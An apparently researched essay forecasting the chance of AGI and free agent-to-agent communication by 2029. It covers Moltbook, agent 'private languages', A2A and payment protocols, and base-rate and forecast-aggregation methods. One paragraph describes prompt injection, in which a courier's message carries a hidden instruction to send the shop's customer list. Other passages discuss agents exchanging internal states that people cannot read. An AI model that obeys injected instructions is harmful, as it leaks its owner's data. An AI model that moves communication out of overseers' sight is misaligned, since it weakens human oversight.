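Moltbook comes closest to a public place where agents talk without a person approving each message. The site appeared in late January 2026 and lets agents post, reply and vote, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Quand les agents IA échappent au contrôle*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) analyzes over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, an average of roughly 124 contributions per agent.

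The paper reports many of the patterns seen on human forums, such as a few very active members, a few very popular posts, and attention that soon fades from each post. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the length of the discussion. The similarities are not surprising, because language models learned to write partly from human forums.

The totals don't show how much the agents did on their own. A person sets up each agent and can tell it what to post. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that nothing stopped a person from pretending to be an agent. Some of the most alarming posts may therefore have come from people.

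Moltbook still shows that agents with different owners can exchange millions of ordinary-language messages. But they all do it on one site, which sets the format and controls the accounts. A bad reply there also does little harm, whereas the shop loses money if its agent books the wrong van.

### Private languages

The best-known story about machines inventing a language is mostly wrong. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues), published by Facebook researchers in June 2017, describes two programs that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. The programs learned from 5,808 conversations between people, then practiced against each other and earned points for good deals. They earned no points for proper English, so they drifted into strings such as "to me to me to me".

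The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they let only one program learn during practice, while the other kept the English it had learned from people. A month later, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the programs down because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The programs' repetition may have carried some meaning, such as how many balls a program wanted, but it did not frighten the researchers, and they could prevent it.

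A 2025 demonstration called GibberLink caused similar excitement. At a hackathon in London that February, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had one AI agent phone another about booking a hotel for a wedding. Once both confirmed they were AI agents, they switched from spoken English to rapid beeps.

The agents' developers had instructed them to switch to beeps, and an existing free program called ggwave turned their text into tones. Anyone with the same program can turn the tones back into text, and the English appeared on screen during the demonstration. The beeps weren't much faster than speech: the program sends 8 to 16 characters a second, while a person speaking 150 words a minute says about 15. The switch mainly reduces computing, because neither agent has to generate or recognize speech.

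Research on passing internal states goes much further. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which hold far more detail than the next word it writes. When one model writes a message for another, most of that detail is lost. Researchers have therefore tried sending the numbers directly:

- *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate one model's stored numbers into a form that a different model could use. The pair was about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and about twice as fast.
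- *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) let several agents share their numbers without extra training. They wrote 71% to 84% less text and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

For now, these messages meet the check for a form people can't read. A person looking at them would see only millions of numbers, and researchers can recover only part of the meaning. The messages are also faster and cheaper, which gives companies a reason to use them.

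But sending internal states makes it harder for strangers' agents to communicate. In *Cache-to-Cache*, each pair of models needed its own trained translator, so strangers would again have to make arrangements in advance, which ordinary language had made unnecessary. Both owners would also have to give access to their models' internals, which companies usually protect. If such messages spread, they will probably spread first among agents owned by one company, while the shop and the courier continue to use text.

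Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, gave the best-known forecast about machines communicating freely. In a May 2024 interview with the magazine *Noema*, he said people believed agents would eventually develop their own language to communicate with each other. He thought people would then no longer understand what the models were doing, and suggested unplugging the computers. He expected this world of powerful agents working together within five years rather than ten, or by about May 2029.

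Large teams of agents now work together, so part of the forecast has come true early. But agents have not developed their own language in ordinary use. They mostly send each other text that people can read, and in the experiments on internal states, people designed the channel. Schmidt didn't say what would count as their own language. Under a loose definition, Facebook's programs had one seven years before the interview. A stricter test would require agents to develop the language without instructions, use it for real work, and leave their owners unable to translate it.

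### What still limits communication between strangers

The courier's agent has to check who is asking before it sends a van. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let an agent verify that a card comes from the company it names. Berners-Lee and colleagues had proposed digital signatures for the same purpose in 2001. But a signature can't show whether the company is honest or which person the agent is acting for.

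Eon, a cloud data company, ran into that second problem when it put several agents behind A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant about salaries, and the assistant passes the question to a payroll agent. If the request identifies only the assistant, the payroll agent can't tell whether this employee may see the answer. Eon's messages also didn't include enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Its engineers would still choose A2A, so they evidently think they can fill these gaps.

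The need for permission is the obstacle most likely to keep people involved. Few owners want an agent to spend their money without limits, but approving every purchase removes much of the benefit. As a compromise, an owner can approve a rule in advance, such as "book any delivery this week that costs less than $200". By April 2026, more than 60 organizations supported the Agent Payments Protocol, a way to authorize payments between agents. One extension keeps a signed record of the user's consent. If owners come to trust such rules, agents could make deals without a person approving each one.

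The law is less of an obstacle than people may expect. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. Companies can't easily blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less clear who pays when the shop's agent misunderstands the courier's agent and both followed their instructions. Until courts or contracts settle that, cautious companies will probably limit their agents to small deals or known partners.

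Malicious messages are a harder problem because they exploit the flexibility that made today's agents possible. In a fixed format, the field for the sofa's weight can hold only a number, but in an ordinary-language message, a dishonest courier could add an instruction to send over the shop's customer list. A language model reads instructions and information as the same kind of text, so it may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what an agent may see and do, or by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, but both measures make communication less free.

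Finally, many website owners don't want other people's agents on their sites. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. That November, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself, while Perplexity argued that users should be free to choose their own assistants. A shop that earns revenue from ads has a reason to block agents that ignore them. More capable AI wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the owners decide which agents to allow.

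## Arriving at a probability

A forecaster still has to turn this evidence into a probability. Many of the inputs below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, before we look at the details of this one. General AI has never happened, so its observed frequency is zero, which is the right probability only if general AI is impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years of failure, his rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2).

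AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without producing general AI. The chance of failing again is then 71/72 in 2027, 72/73 in 2028 and 73/74 in 2029. The chance of failing in all three years is the product of these, 71/74, so the chance of success by the end of 2029 is 3/74, or about 4%.

This is only a starting point, because the rule knows nothing about AI. In 1956 it would have given general AI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast, and that a rule which starts too high will still be too high decades later. He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, which the forecaster chooses. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

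1 / (N + n/v)

The number v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1/100, 100 years of failure lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1.

To choose N, he looked at other things people have tried to do. Eleven successful projects in science and technology took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1 in 170 per year. He settled on 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. With v = 1 and 70 failed years, the choice of N gives these results:

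| First-year chance | Chance of general AI in 2027–2029 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.1% |
| 1/100 (top of Davidson's preferred range) | 1.7% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central guess) | 0.8% |
| 1/1000 (bottom of the range) | 0.3% |

### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, and each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power.

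Computing power gives the highest figure because so much of its growth is recent. On Davidson's assumptions, the largest training run grew by a factor of about 10¹⁸ between 1956 and 2020, or nearly 18 tenfold steps. It has since grown fourfold a year, adding about four more steps. Three more years at that pace, to the end of 2029, would add another 1.8. That would increase the number of steps since 1956 by about 8%, but the time elapsed by only 4%.

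Davidson's combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 6% for the years before 2030. If the 6% was spread evenly over 2021–2029, four points fell in years that have already passed without general AI. Dividing the remaining two points by the 96% chance of reaching this point without it gives about 2%.

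A high starting probability can even make the final one lower. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson imagined someone who began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. Because that rule gives a high chance of early success, the decades of failure up to 2020 would raise the chance of impossibility to 92% and reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 1.6%. If the same person had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

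All these figures describe what someone could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that it hadn't yet succeeded. Davidson thought the method's near-term figures were too high because the AI of 2021 was so far from general. That objection is much weaker now. The method also can't distinguish between similar definitions of AGI.

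### Combining forecasts

Forecasts from people who have looked at AI are much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 5% chance that AI will beat professionals at nearly everything by the end of 2029. Erdil put the chance of a similar milestone before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%, which we can raise to 60% to include 2029 itself.

The plain average of 5%, 20% and 60% is 28%. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, which takes three steps:

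1. Convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each (−2.94, −1.39 and 0.41) and average them, which gives −1.31.
3. Convert back. The odds are e^(−1.31), or 0.27, and the probability is 0.27/1.27, or 21%.

The gap between the plain and log-odds averages widens when somebody is very confident, as in Adamczewski's two-person example. If the lowest forecast were 0.5% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall from 28% to 27%, but the log-odds average would fall from 21% to 11%. Adamczewski found that the plain average in the 2023 survey of AI researchers behaved roughly like a log-odds average in which nobody could answer below 10% or above 90%.

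Averaging log-odds is better if the person who says 0.5% knows something the others don't, because the combined forecast should then move a lot toward 0.5%. When we have no idea which expert to trust, the plain average of the probabilities is better, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues.

We mostly don't know which forecasters to trust on general AI, so the plain average is the better default. Calculating both is still useful, because a large gap between them shows that the answer depends heavily on one or two confident people.

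### Forecasts that share evidence

Both kinds of average always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right probability can lie outside that range when forecasters know different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. An observer should now give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed.

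Suppose two observers both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, they saw two heads between them, which a fair coin produces only a quarter of the time, and the answer rises to 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't combine them properly without knowing whether they are based on the same evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) concludes that averaging works well when forecasters collaborate closely, but that the combined forecast should be more extreme than the average when they studied separate evidence.

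Most forecasts of general AI rest on shared evidence, like the reports of the observers who watched the same flip. Suppose two more people read METR's November report and also say 60%. The plain average rises from 28% to 41% across all five forecasts, although the two new forecasters have added no evidence. Grouping forecasts that rest on the same evidence, averaging within each group, and counting each group once brings the answer back to 28%.

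Adding the 2% base rate as a fourth forecast would lower the average from 28% to 22%, but it could count the same evidence twice, because all three forecasters already know that AI research has gone 70 years without success.

### Three definitions, three answers

The same method gives very different answers for different definitions. For a weak definition, the easier of two Metaculus questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. In 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance by September 23, 2026, 50% by September 3, 2027, and 75% by November 1, 2029, which implies about 76% by the end of 2029. But if nobody has announced such a system by early December 2026, we have to remove the roughly 30% chance that the forecast gave to earlier dates, which leaves (76 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 66%.

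The Metaculus question about the four-part test is the closest to Kurzweil's definition of AGI, a machine that can do any cognitive task an educated person can. The forecast gave a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 50% chance by November 2030, which implies about 42% by the end of 2029. Very little of that probability was for dates that have already passed, so the table uses 42% without adjustment. The strong definition of AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's, paired with the three forecasts already used.

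The other four inputs are invented. The only constraint is that nobody may give an easier milestone a lower probability than a harder one.

| Definition | Cautious forecast | Middle forecast | Fast forecast | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: "weakly general" AI | 50% | 66% | 95% | 70% | 77% |
| Middle: Kurzweil's AGI | 15% | 42% | 75% | 44% | 42% |
| Strong: AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 5% | 20% | 60% | 28% | 21% |

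Changing the definition of AGI moves the plain average by 42 points, while changing the method of averaging moves the result by at most seven. Two people who put "AGI by 2029" at 70% and 28% may disagree only about what the term means.

### Removing the condition "no deliberate slowdown"

Some of the fastest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. To remove that condition, we need the chance of a slowdown and the chance that general AI arrives in time anyway:

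P(AGI) = P(no slowdown) × P(AGI if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI despite a slowdown)

Suppose the 60% in the last row is subject to this condition, a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and AGI would still have a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline if it did. The forecast without the condition is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which lowers the average for the strong definition from 28% to 25%. The other inputs should stay the same unless they are also subject to the condition. The panel's forecast, for example, already reflects what its members expect governments to do.

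The calculation changes if the forecaster means that AGI *would* arrive by the deadline in 60% of cases if people left it alone. People are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast, so the forecaster needs the chance of a slowdown in those cases, not the overall chance. Suppose people would delay AGI past the deadline in a third of those cases and never intervene otherwise. AGI then arrives on time in two-thirds of the 60%, or 40%. The overall chance of a slowdown is only 20%, so using it would mean multiplying 60% by 80%, which gives 48% and is too high.

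It helps to keep both versions of the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions because officials can't tell from a single probability whether anything they do would change it.

### The chance of both halves

The claim about 2029 also includes machines communicating freely. Suppose a reader gives a 44% chance to Kurzweil's AGI and a 60% chance to agents that routinely make deals with strangers' agents, without prior arrangement and without a person approving each deal. The chance of both can't be more than 44%, the lower of the two. It also can't be less than 4%, because the two probabilities add up to 104% and must overlap by at least the 4 points above 100%.

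Multiplying gives 26%, but this is right only if the two are independent. Davidson's example of a case where multiplying is natural is a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building more than a kilometer tall, since success at one says little about the others. General AI and communication between agents are more closely connected. The formula that always works is

P(both) = P(general AI) × P(free communication if there is general AI)

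If the reader thinks general AI would raise the chance of free communication from 60% to 75%, the probability of both is 0.44 × 75% = 33%. To be consistent, the reader must then give free communication only about a 48% chance without general AI. If that seems too low, one of the other numbers needs to change.

People can make the same mistake within the first half of the claim. If we split general AI into ten abilities, give each a 90% chance and multiply, we get only 35%. But a single advance, such as a good substitute for long-term memory, could supply several of these abilities at once, so the true figure could be much closer to 90%.

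The probability also depends on what "communicate freely" means. If it only means exchanging messages, machines have done that for decades, so the two forecasts together are exactly as likely as general AI alone. If it means communicating in a form that the machines' owners can't read, free communication could easily be less likely than general AI.

### Keeping the forecast current

A useful record of a forecast has a date, a definition, a deadline, any conditions and a probability. A forecaster might write, "On December 5, 2026, I put the probability at 44% that AI able to do any cognitive task an educated adult can will be on sale by December 31, 2029. This estimate allows for slowdowns." Without the definition, the forecaster could later claim to have meant something easier.

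The next step is to decide in advance what evidence would change the estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates the method with a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have the disease than for people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, so the chance of having the disease rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

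The same arithmetic shows how strong the evidence about AI has to be. Raising Laplace's 4% to the 28% in the last row of the table requires evidence that is about nine times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't. Raising 2% to 28% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely. A reader who thinks recent progress is weaker evidence than that should choose a lower number.

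We estimate how likely each future observation would be in both kinds of world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The table adds two more. All the probabilities are illustrative, and the last two columns start from 44%.

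| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if AGI arrives by 2029 | Chance if it doesn't | New forecast if it happens | New forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes multiweek software projects alone | 90% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| AI automates over half of AI research | 70% | 30% | 65% | 25% |
| An agent improves over three months in a real job without retraining | 60% | 20% | 70% | 28% |
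| A law or agreement limits training | 10% | 25% | 24% | 49% |

AI systems completing multiweek software projects would raise the forecast only a little, because the trend in time horizons already leads us to expect it. Failure to complete them would lower it much more. Someone who raises the forecast after every impressive release, including those they expected, will end up too confident.

The rows also overlap. If the first three all happened and we applied each in turn, the forecast would rise from 44% to 88%. The combined change should be smaller, because one better model could produce all three results. Neyman warns about this problem using the example of medical tests, where one false positive can make another more likely.

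Time passing without AGI is evidence too. If the 44% is spread evenly over the 37 months to the deadline, a year without AGI and no other news lowers it to about 35%. If nearly all of it falls in 2029, that first year should barely lower it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual reviews would be too slow if AI changes everything in the late 2020s. Revising the forecast quarterly is more sensible, with an extra revision whenever one of the listed observations occurs. The AI Futures Project explains each revision, so readers can see whether new evidence or a new method moved the date. In April 2026, for example, its medians for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything moved about a year and a half earlier. Other work delayed the group's August revision, so Lifland and colleagues called it "Q2.5".

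Old entries should stay in the record unchanged, so that in January 2030 the forecaster can calculate a Brier score for each one and see whether the revisions improved the forecast or merely followed the news.
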